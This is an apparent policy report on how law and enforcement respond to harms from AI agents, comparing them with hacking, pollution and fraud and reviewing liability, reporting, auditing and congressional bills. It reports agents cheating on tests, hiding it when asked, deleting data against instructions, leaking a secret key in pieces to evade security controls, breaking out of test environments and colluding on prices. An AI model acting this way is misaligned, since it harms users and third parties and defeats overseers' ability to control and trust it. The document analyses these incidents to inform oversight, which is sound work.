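Every list of incidents also depends on who chooses to publish them. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an evaluator's list of 44 cases, took 21 from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. It warns that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents. Ranking developers by this list would penalize the one that disclosed the most.

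Even reported incidents can be hard to find. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) drew 695 agent incidents from two general databases, then checked a random 280 of the 2,775 records that its search had passed over. Of these, 23 also qualified as agent incidents. If the rest were similar, the search missed about 2,775 × 23 / 280 ≈ 228 incidents and found roughly three quarters of the total. The check could not detect harms that nobody had reported to either database.

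### How often agents cheat

Tests can produce a failure rate, which a registry cannot do because nobody knows how many tasks agents complete without trouble. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a measure of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which the agent cheated.

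Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, defeating the purpose of a task while technically completing it, and crossing a boundary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without telling anyone.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. The rate was 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's older Gemini 3.8 Flash. The order of the best models is uncertain, since another model that scored 4.1% had a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8%, but a margin of that size can't explain the gap between 0.8% and 50.9%.

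A developer whose agents cheat in half of all runs will find it hard to argue that cheating is unavoidable when a rival has almost eliminated it on the same test. A court could use that comparison to judge whether the developer took reasonable care, without having to decide what the software intended.

The rates do not measure how much harm cheating does. A scenario may offer more tempting shortcuts than ordinary work, and deleting a file in a test harms nobody. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking them. It pays for its public tests itself but sells private ones to AI developers.

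AI agents that cheat often conceal it as well. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on hacking tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

### Refunds, small claims and an injunction

The best-known ruling on this kind of harm dates from 2024. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt, who was asking about fares to his grandmother's funeral, that customers could claim the bereavement discount after flying. The airline refused to pay, and argued before a small claims tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

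The ruling rests on a strong principle, that a company is responsible for its chatbot just as it is for its website, but it is a weak deterrent. Moffatt had kept a screenshot, had lost enough to justify a C$125 filing fee and was willing to argue with an airline. The tribunal decided only Moffatt's claim, so the case did not establish how many other customers had received the same answer.

Most cases never lead to a lawsuit or regulatory order. In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database despite instructions to change nothing. The chief executive apologised publicly and offered a refund. Apologies and refunds are probably more common than the record suggests, because lawsuits, regulatory orders and settlements are the responses most likely to reach the press, according to *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026).

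Courts have moved faster for a large plaintiff. Amazon sued Perplexity over its shopping agent, and four months later, in March 2026, a federal judge ordered Perplexity to stop, reasoning that a customer's permission did not amount to Amazon's. An appeals court soon suspended the order. Olson would predict the quick ruling against Perplexity, because a single rich company bore the whole loss.

In July 2024 a federal judge in California let a man sue Workday, whose software screens job applicants for many employers, on the theory that Workday is legally the employers' agent. The next year she allowed older applicants across the country to join a claim of age discrimination. Workday told the court that employers had used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications during the period the claim covers. No single applicant could have seen a pattern of discrimination across that many rejections,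 and the court has not yet decided whether there was one.

A new European directive on product liability will explicitly recognise one harm without casualties, damage to data. It applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, counts software as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for defects that destroy or corrupt data, as long as the data were not for professional use. Someone whose agent erased the family photographs could claim, but PocketOS could not. A customer whom an agent had overcharged could not claim either, because the directive does not cover purely financial loss.

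### Rents that nobody could compare

Rent-setting software in the United States is an example of software that costs millions of people money. RealPage, a Texas company, sold landlords a program that used private data from competing landlords to recommend rents. In December 2024 White House economists estimated that such programs had cost tenants at least $3.8 billion in 2023, or about $70 a month for each affected home. Tenants could notice an extra $70 a month, but they couldn't know what rent a competitive market would have set.

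The Justice Department and several states sued RealPage in August 2024. Under a settlement it accepted in November 2025, the company may train its software on private data only if the data is at least a year old, and it must let a monitor check its compliance. It paid the federal government no fine and admitted no wrongdoing. In a separate class action, landlords and other defendants had agreed by then to pay tenants just over $141 million, less than 4% of one year's estimated loss.

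The response was stronger than it looks from the sums alone, because New York passed a law against this kind of rent-setting and California tightened its competition law, both in October 2025. As with breach notification, legislators acted even though no one had died, once they had a company to blame and a rule that cost most businesses nothing. The penalty was still far too small to deter a similar scheme.

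The landlords in the RealPage case had knowingly handed over their data, which gave prosecutors an advantage they may lack with AI agents. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer let agents running on GPT-4 set prices in a simulated market. The agents settled on prices above the competitive level although nobody had told them to collude. The main American antitrust law punishes agreements, so companies whose agents separately learn to keep prices high may break no law. The simulation was simple and the model is now old, but the law has not changed to cover such cases.

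### Agents compared with hackers, polluters and fraudsters

The table compares two kinds of agent misconduct with the three harms whose enforcement records are known. The entries are rough judgements about typical cases.

| | Hacking | Pollution | Fraud | Agent breakouts | Small losses from ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do victims notice? | Usually | Rarely | Often too late | Sometimes | Rarely |
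| Can authorities trace it? | Rarely, if it comes from abroad | To a plant, but not to a death | Companies yes, online gangs rarely | Yes, once the developer looks | Yes, if the company opens its logs |
| Victims per case | One to thousands | Thousands or more | One to millions | A few organisations | Thousands to millions |
| Who is responsible? | Many gangs, some states | Many firms | Many people and firms | A few developers | A few developers and very many firms that use their agents |
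| Clear intent | Yes | Sometimes | Yes, but hard to prove inside a company | Disputed | Seldom |
| Public dread | Some | Little | Little | Strong | Little |

The optimistic case is that harms by AI agents are easier to trace than other diffuse harms. Unlike a polluting chimney or a careless clerk, an agent usually leaves a record of its commands, and often of its reasoning. Investigators can also repeat an agent's failure, whereas they can't rerun a death from air pollution to find out which factory caused it. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* sorted its eligible incidents into 38 classes, chose 56 representative cases and rebuilt 55 of them.

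A few developers are also behind most agents, so a regulator that changed the behaviour of five or six companies would change how agents behave almost everywhere. Nuclear regulators had a similar advantage after Three Mile Island. The large spread in Gray Swan's results suggests that developers can control how often their agents cheat.

Each of these advantages has limits. Companies own the logs, and Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) note in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that public databases usually leave out agents' reasoning because it is sensitive and reporting is voluntary. Logs can also lack detail. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* explains that if OpenClaw deleted the emails through a general command line, a check of its records might reveal an unapproved command but not which emails it removed.

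Even if there are few developers, as there may be, each failure involves many parties. Anthropic made the model that deleted the PocketOS database, Cursor made the tool that ran it, and PocketOS chose to use it, so each can blame the others. EU reporting guidelines assume that one system causes each incident, but Tech Policy Press published a warning that looking for a single culprit will not work once agents interact.

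Intent is the weakest point in prosecuting harms by AI agents. Prosecutors won long sentences for Madoff and Volkswagen's engineers by proving that a person had lied. MIT's analysis of the AI Incident Database classifies about half of all reported incidents as intentional, but an ordinary agent's mistake usually doesn't involve a person lying. Some agents do act as if they had something to hide. Mawson describes an OpenAI agent that published a secret access key in pieces to get past security controls. Such behavior may make the public angrier, but it doesn't show that any person is guilty.

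Victims may not notice the harm. Suppose an online shop's agent handles 40 million requests a year and wrongly refuses a $20 refund in one of every 200. The shop keeps $4 million that belongs to 200,000 customers. If one in a hundred complains, the shop receives five or six complaints a day, which looks normal. The shop could find the error by searching its saved conversations, but it has little reason to look because the error is profitable. If the agent had wrongly granted the refunds, the accounts department would have noticed within weeks. Companies will therefore tend to fix mistakes that cost them money and overlook those that cost their customers money, even if nobody intends this.

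I think the pessimistic case is stronger for small losses than for breakouts, because traceability helps only if somebody investigates. Somebody does investigate breakouts, because they are frightening and the victim is an organisation. The most likely response to an error like the shop's is the one RealPage received, a change of practice and a payment much smaller than the loss, and only after journalists or a class action lawyer had found the pattern. A harsher response would require internal messages showing that managers knew and did nothing.

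When criminals use agents for fraud, the harm should be classed as fraud. The criminal's intent is plain, so the software will not complicate a conviction. But an agent that can hold thousands of conversations at once lets a gang run more frauds with fewer members, which leaves fewer people for the police to find.

### Five forecasts

According to Mawson, the consulting firm Gartner predicts that by 2029 at least 70% of organisations using agents in production will have had a significant incident partly because of inadequate controls. Even if the true share is half that, there will be plenty of cases to test the forecasts made here. The probabilities in those forecasts are judgements, not the output of a model.

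1. By 30 June 2029 a public authority somewhere will have fined an AI developer, or made it pay a settlement, because its agent broke into an outside computer system (65%). The European Commission, the planned Australian regulator and the American authorities could each do this. California's attorney general also subpoenaed OpenAI in September 2026. If nobody has acted by then, the response to breakouts will look much more like the response to state hacking.

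2. By 31 December 2028 no authority in the United States, Britain or the EU will have imposed a penalty above $50 million on a company whose AI agent cost customers less than $100 each on average, unless the authority shows that managers ordered or knew about the error (85%). A large penalty without such proof would be strong evidence against the view that diffuse harm draws a weak response.

3. By the same date neither the US Justice Department nor the European Commission will have brought a case over prices that rival companies' AI agents raised without sharing private data and without any human agreement (85%). A new law could make this forecast wrong, and so could one leaked log in which two agents discuss prices.

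4. By 31 December 2028 an American court will have sentenced someone to at least five years in prison for a fraud in which AI agents held most of the conversations with victims (70%). American fraud sentences rise with the money lost, so a judge would not need any casualties to reach that length.

5. Fewer than 1% of the frauds that police in England and Wales record in the year to March 2028 will have led to a charge by the end of that year (95%). The rate was about 0.3% in the figures published in 2025. If agents make it easier to trace fraudsters, because the companies that run the models hand over their logs, the rate should rise well above that level, and this forecast could fail.

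## What has strengthened norms elsewhere, and whether it would work for AI agents

These forecasts assume that governments mostly leave the rules as they are. Governments could instead copy measures that have worked against other harms that victims don't notice or have too little reason to sue over. The evidence for these measures ranges from randomised experiments to plausible stories.

### Reports that do not wait for an injury

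In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and narrowly missed a ridge in Virginia. United warned its own pilots but had no channel for warning those at other airlines. About six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the ridge, killing all 92 people aboard.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System the next year. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics report errors and close calls, whether or not anybody got hurt. NASA runs the system because NASA has no power over a pilot's licence. It removes names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days normally avoids a fine or suspension. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

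The system has received more than 2 million reports, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. Nobody has established how many crashes it prevented, partly because the FAA also made airlines fit ground-proximity alarms after the TWA crash. But harmless incidents are plentiful. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm, so a threshold based on injury would exclude most of the incidents an industry could learn from.

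American railways copied the system with little success. Only 23 of 800 companies took part, and some of those left because they thought it ineffective. AI companies may be no keener to join, since they compete fiercely and guard technical details. Their staff also have almost no unions, which help run some of the FAA's other reporting programmes. But AI companies are in a similar position to the airlines in 1974. Agents built by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all attacked outside organisations during tests in 2026, and each company could have learned from a shared system what the others' agents had tried.

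Breach notification laws work by embarrassing the organizations that were breached. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compared American states before and after they adopted such laws, and found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. An earlier version, with data only up to 2006, had found a fall of just under 2%. These effects are small, but the laws require organizations to do little more than send a letter.

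Reporting data breaches to an authority may work better than telling only the victims. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites a 2023 study by Aniket Kesari, who found that complaints of identity theft fell by about 10% where companies had to notify the state attorney general. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the key. Complaints about breaches fell by 13% in states that closed this loophole.

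Legislators could easily write a similar duty for AI agents. A developer that learned its agent had entered someone else's computer would have to tell the owner and a regulator within, say, 72 hours, whatever the damage. OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare portal. The exemptions for tests and research in existing AI laws could create a loophole like the one for encryption, because many of the known breakouts happened during tests.

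### Liability without intent or a large loss

Under strict liability, whoever causes a harm pays for it even if they were careful, so courts would no longer have to ask whether any person intended or should have foreseen what the software did.

Strict liability has a mixed record. In the early twentieth century, American states replaced lawsuits over injuries at work with workers' compensation, under which employers pay regardless of fault. The economist Price Fishback found in 1987 that deaths in coal mines rose after the change, probably because miners had less reason to be careful and companies could not cheaply supervise them. For modern industry, Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated in 1990 that deaths at work would be up to a third higher without workers' compensation. Strict liability therefore seems to work best when it applies to people who can control the risk. For AI agents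 that is often the developer, given the gap between the best and worst models in Gray Swan's tests, although a user who gives an agent the password to a live database also has some control.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a strict liability law for American states. It would let victims bring class actions and would ban contracts that force them into private arbitration. But its rule for developers that publish a model's weights covers only catastrophic harm, so that rule would not help somebody who lost $20. Another of the institute's draft laws (Future of Life Institute, 2026) treats developers as manufacturers and lets courts hold everyone in the supply chain jointly liable, so a victim could collect the whole sum from any one of them. That would help a customer of PocketOS, who otherwise has to work out whether Anthropic, Cursor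 or PocketOS was to blame for the deleted database.

Some laws address small losses by setting fixed damages for each violation, so victims do not have to prove what they lost. Under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, a company that collects fingerprints or face scans without consent owes $1,000 for a careless violation and $5,000 for a deliberate one. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a class action under this law.

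With damages fixed at $500 per customer, the customer who lost $10 to a false fee could expect 0.6 × $500 = $300 from suing instead of $6. The online shop whose agent wrongly refused refunds to 200,000 customers would owe them $100 million for the $4 million it kept, so even a 4% chance of having to pay would cancel out the gain.

Such sums can become excessive. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that each scan was a separate violation. The restaurant chain White Castle, which scanned its workers' fingers, estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. The legislature limited damages to one award per person the next year. An agent can repeat a mistake a million times in a day, so a law on agents would need the same limit from the start.

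American federal courts also refuse to award fixed damages to people who suffered no concrete harm. In 2021 the Supreme Court rejected the claims of 6,332 people whom the credit bureau TransUnion had wrongly flagged as possible terrorists, because nobody had shown that TransUnion sent their files to anyone. State courts can still allow such claims.

Liability achieves little if the company behind an agent can't pay. Compulsory insurance addresses this and gives insurers a reason to check on their customers. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White reported in 2011 that leaks from underground fuel tanks in Michigan fell by more than 20% after the state stopped paying for clean-ups and owners had to turn to private insurers, who charge more for risky tanks.

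Compulsory car insurance, by contrast, led to more traffic deaths in American states, according to a 2004 study by Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia, presumably because insured drivers were less careful. An insurer probably has to know a customer's risk well to reduce it. An insurer that could read an AI agent's logs might eventually set premiums for agents as accurately as for fuel tanks, but it would be guessing at first because only a few hundred losses have been documented.

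### Finding out

Employees often know about misconduct long before anyone outside the company. The False Claims Act gives people who expose fraud against the US government between 15% and 30% of the money recovered. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck and colleagues tested whether such rewards matter. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds at health care companies, where the rewards often apply because the government pays many of the bills, and 14% in other industries. Health care differs in other ways, but the rewards are the most likely reason for so large a gap.

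California's SB 53 protects some employees of AI developers from retaliation for whistleblowing but does not offer them a reward. Whistleblowers came forward in the summer of 2026 anyway, according to a letter to Senate leaders from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and allied organisations (ARI, 2026). Rewards are normally a share of a penalty, so they would be worth nothing for breakouts until some law penalised breakouts.

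Outside auditors are another source of information, but it matters who chooses and pays them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 factories in Gujarat, India, where companies normally hire their own pollution auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories went on to pollute less.

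Investigators also need records that tie an agent's actions to its operator. Hugging Face could see an intrusion in July 2026, but only OpenAI could establish whose agents were responsible. A log linking each action to an agent, its instructions and a responsible company would make attribution faster, if the company could not edit it. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) argues that oversight starts too late unless someone records events as they happen and an independent party verifies the records.

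Better records don't always reduce harm. Since December 2017 most American lorry drivers have had to log their hours on a device connected to the engine, which is much harder to falsify than a paper logbook. Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller found in 2021 that drivers broke the limits on working hours much less often after the change, but crashes did not fall, and drivers at small firms made up for lost time by driving more dangerously. Developers might similarly train agents to avoid only the misconduct that logs record.

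### Penalties that rise with repetition

Suppose a factory could stop a leak for $50,000 but plans to close in four years. If the fine is a constant $10,000 a year, ignoring the leak costs only $40,000, so the factory does nothing. Suppose instead that the fine is $1,000 for the first violation, $5,000 for the second and $100,000 for each one after that. The factory fixes the leak after the first fine, and the regulator collects only $1,000. Escalating fines take few resources to enforce because regulators rarely have to impose the largest ones.

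The EPA does something similar by treating repeat offenders as "high priority violators", who face closer scrutiny and larger fines. In *Escalation of Scrutiny* (2020), Wesley Blundell, Gautam Gowrisankaran and Ashley Langer used plants' records to estimate how costly plants find fines, scrutiny and investment in cleaner equipment. When they simulated a policy that collected the same total in fines but treated every violator alike, damage from pollution rose by 164%. The simulation assumes that regulators follow through, which the EPA's recent record makes doubtful.

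Escalating penalties suit AI agents well because they don't depend on proving intent. A first breakout may be bad luck, but a second one through the same gap in the test environment shows that the company did not fix a known fault. A regulator could respond to the first with an order to fix the gap, to the second with a fine, and to the third with a ban on such tests until an outsider has inspected them. OpenAI's own pause in training suggests that a ban would hurt a company far more than any fine in the current state laws.

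Escalation should depend on a company's rate of incidents per task, or on whether it has left a reported cause unfixed, rather than on its total number of violations. A company whose agents do a billion tasks a year will have more incidents than one whose agents do a million, even if the first company's agents are safer.

### Counts and names

The measure that follows most directly from the casualty explanation is making statistical victims visible, but the evidence that this works on the public is weak. The donation experiments found little effect, and the publicity over Ella Adoo-Kissi-Debrah's death led to no charges.

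Naming the offender has a better record. From 2009 the US workplace safety agency generally issued a press release for violations with fines above about $40,000. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Matthew Johnson compared cases just above and just below that cutoff. After a press release, other workplaces in the area complied better and had fewer injuries. The agency would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

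Publishing counts of harm can also work when each count is tied to a named company. The United States has published figures on companies' toxic chemical releases since 1989, under a law Congress passed after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. A 1995 study by James Hamilton found that firms in the first list lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day it came out. Reported releases fell by nearly half over the next decade, although part of that drop may reflect changes in how companies estimated them.

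Under the American state laws on AI, the public will see only anonymous summaries of incidents, without the developers' names, which seem to matter most. A more useful table would name each developer and show how many times its agents had acted on outside systems without permission and how many tasks they had completed. It would also need to show who found each incident, so that it doesn't penalise developers for being open.

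### The bills in Congress

Sara Jacobs, a Democrat who sponsors the SAFE AI Act, complained in a statement from her office that companies write their own rules while "their own models break out of test environments" (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Her argument relied on breakouts that had injured nobody.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares her proposal with two others. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place.

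| Bill | Who checks the models | Control over releases | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards, but the government could block dangerous models | Revised since July |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Developers would need approval before each release | Newly introduced |
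| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block them | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require developers to report loss of control of a model or theft of its weights even if nobody died or got hurt, whereas the state laws require a death or injury, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. The Hugging Face breach would probably count as a loss of control. A developer could owe up to $1 million per violation per day, so a report 29 days late might cost $29 million if each day's delay counted. Illinois can charge at most $1 million for a first violation.

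That version does less on the other measures. Its fines would grow with each day of delay but not with each repeated offence. Only the federal and state attorneys general could enforce them, so a customer who lost $20 could not sue under the bill. None of its nine sections deals with whistleblowers. It would require the largest developers to publish redacted versions of their audit reports, which would at least link the findings to a named company. The government could stop a model only if it posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. The bill defines catastrophe much as California does, so the government's strongest power would still depend on a forecast of casualties or enormous losses.

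Of the three, only the SAFE AI Act is reported to include liability without intent. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, as in the Hugging Face breach. It might also cover a shop's customers, depending on how the final text treats small financial losses. But most of its provisions, except its emergency powers to halt a model, would take effect only 18 months after it became law.

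A narrower bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would only require companies to tell the Commerce Department within seven days about certain dangerous incidents, including attempts by a model to evade human oversight, PYMNTS reports. Because it covers attempts, the bill would capture near misses, which the state laws mostly leave out.

Another bipartisan proposal would set up a board to review cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). The obvious model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes but cannot punish anyone, so airlines and manufacturers are more willing to cooperate. The Trump administration dismissed the members of an earlier cyber review board in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American phone companies. A board created by Congress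 would be harder to dismiss.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

AI companies have begun to admit outside evaluators without waiting for Congress. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six staff of the non-profit METR had access similar to that of Anthropic employees, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which covers four organisations working within an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

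An evaluator with access to a company's internal alerts could have learned about the agent that reached the internet in May 2026, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. That would have been much better than the investigation OpenAI commissioned afterwards, which covered a single week.

Placing evaluators on site, as bank regulators do with examiners, helps only if the evaluators have to act on what they see. Dozens of government examiners worked inside Wells Fargo while its employees were opening accounts without customers' consent. The regulator's own review later found that it had known of 700 whistleblower complaints about sales practices in 2010 and had failed to follow them up properly.

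The experiment in Gujarat suggests a different weakness, which is that Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own evaluators, who know that a company can decline to renew an arrangement it dislikes. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, but the researchers in Gujarat found they had to stop companies from hiring their own auditors. A regulator could assign auditors at random, pay them out of a levy on all developers and send a second team to repeat some of the tests. There may not yet be enough qualified evaluators for this, and random assignment would add little if only three or four organisations can do the work.

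Government staff would avoid the conflict over fees, but the government might not be able to hire skilled enough people at civil service pay. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Senator Adam Schiff, who introduced the MONITOR Act, praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and wanted the law to require them everywhere. The coalition behind ARI's letter likewise wanted Congress to make audits mandatory and independent.

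### Too many reports

American banks send the government millions of reports of suspicious transactions each year. The economist Előd Takáts argued in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) that heavy fines for failing to report make banks report almost everything, which makes the useful reports hard to find. A fine of $1 million a day could lead AI developers to over-report in the same way.

Better triage and a clearer trigger would both help. The aviation system has received about 40,000 reports a year, more than the 36,500 that one developer would send in the earlier example of a low threshold. Its analysts screen them for urgent hazards and study only some in depth. A rule that required reports only when an agent reached a computer outside the company would require little judgement, so nobody would need to report doubtful cases to be safe. Regulators could also accept a short first notice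 and ask for details only when they wanted them.

### Companies that learn to hide

Companies with something to hide exploit vague rules. When the US road safety regulator asked carmakers for documents about defects, some used misleading language or denied that the faults concerned safety, and one later recalled its cars for those faults. An AI developer could also look less hard for problems, as Arnold and Llerena warned.

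Suppose that reporting a breakout costs a company $2 million in legal fees and lost business, and that a concealed breakout has a 20% chance of being discovered. Reporting is cheaper on average only if being caught costs the company more than $2 million / 0.2 = $10 million, five times the cost of reporting. A higher chance of discovery reduces the penalty required. At 50%, being caught would only have to cost more than $4 million.

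Leniency can raise that chance. Since 1993 the first member of an American price-fixing cartel to confess has normally escaped prosecution if investigators did not already know about the cartel. Nathan Miller estimated in 2009 that this policy reduced the formation of cartels by 59% and raised the rate of detection by 62%. Many agent incidents also involve several companies, such as Google and the laboratory that was testing Gemini when the model hacked three companies. If the first to report paid a much smaller penalty, none could rely on the others to stay silent. When only one company is involved, a whistleblower has to report the incident instead.

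*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues from cases in nuclear power, aviation, health care and cybersecurity that thorough documentation reduces a responsible company's exposure to lawsuits, which gives careful developers a reason to keep good records. This is probably right where courts ask whether the company took reasonable care. Under strict liability, a company is liable even if it took care, so the same documents mainly help the plaintiff. To get good records under strict liability, lawmakers would have to require them.

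### Rules fixed too early

Legislators may write definitions that nobody can apply. In comments on a proposal for mandatory testing, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, noted that Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyber incidents, but four years later officials still had not settled which incidents were reportable. Phrases such as "critical safety incident" could cause the same problem.

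Trahan proposed letting licensed private organisations do the verifying, arguing in an FAQ on a June draft of her bill that they can adapt faster than a federal regulator (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026). This may be true of test methods, but it does not settle what counts as an incident. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended thresholds that officials can adjust or replace as the technology changes. The July version of the FRONTIER Act let officials raise, but not lower, the thresholds of computing power and money that bring a developer under the law, so they could release companies from the rules but not bring more companies under them.

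Some rules also depend less than others on the technology. A rule that people must tell the owner when their agent enters a computer without permission would have made sense in 1988, when Morris released his worm, and will probably make sense for whatever follows today's agents. Limits on how a model may be trained could be out of date within a year.

Letting states set different rules also limits the harm from an early mistake. Researchers could measure the effects of breach notification laws, and of the encryption loophole, only because states adopted different rules at different times. The July bill would have barred states from adding their own rules on audits and incident reports, but the revised bill would leave stronger state laws in place.

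### An advantage for large firms

Compliance costs take a larger share of revenue from small companies. A $5 million annual audit would take 10% of the revenue of a company with $50 million in sales, but 0.1% for one with $5 billion. This can change a market, as it did after Europe's data protection law took effect in 2018. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% for European visitors and dropped small suppliers more often, which made the market 17% more concentrated.

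The FRONTIER Act uses tiers to protect small firms from the expensive duties. In the July version, the annual audit applied only to developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI over three years. Only those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would have to retain a licensed verifier for continuous assessment. That is roughly five companies, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. But a start-up that had raised and spent $2 billion and sold almost nothing would escape the audit, even if its agents were as capable as a large rival's.

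Company size is a sensible test for deciding who must be audited, but a poor one for deciding who must notify victims. A small company's agent can break into a hospital as easily as a large company's can, and writing to the hospital costs almost nothing. Most companies that use agents have never trained a model anywhere near the legal threshold, so a duty to notify would have to cover operators as well as developers. Size is also a poor test for requiring insurance, which matters most for firms that could not pay for the damage themselves. Premiums would burden small firms, but without insurance their victims would bear the cost.
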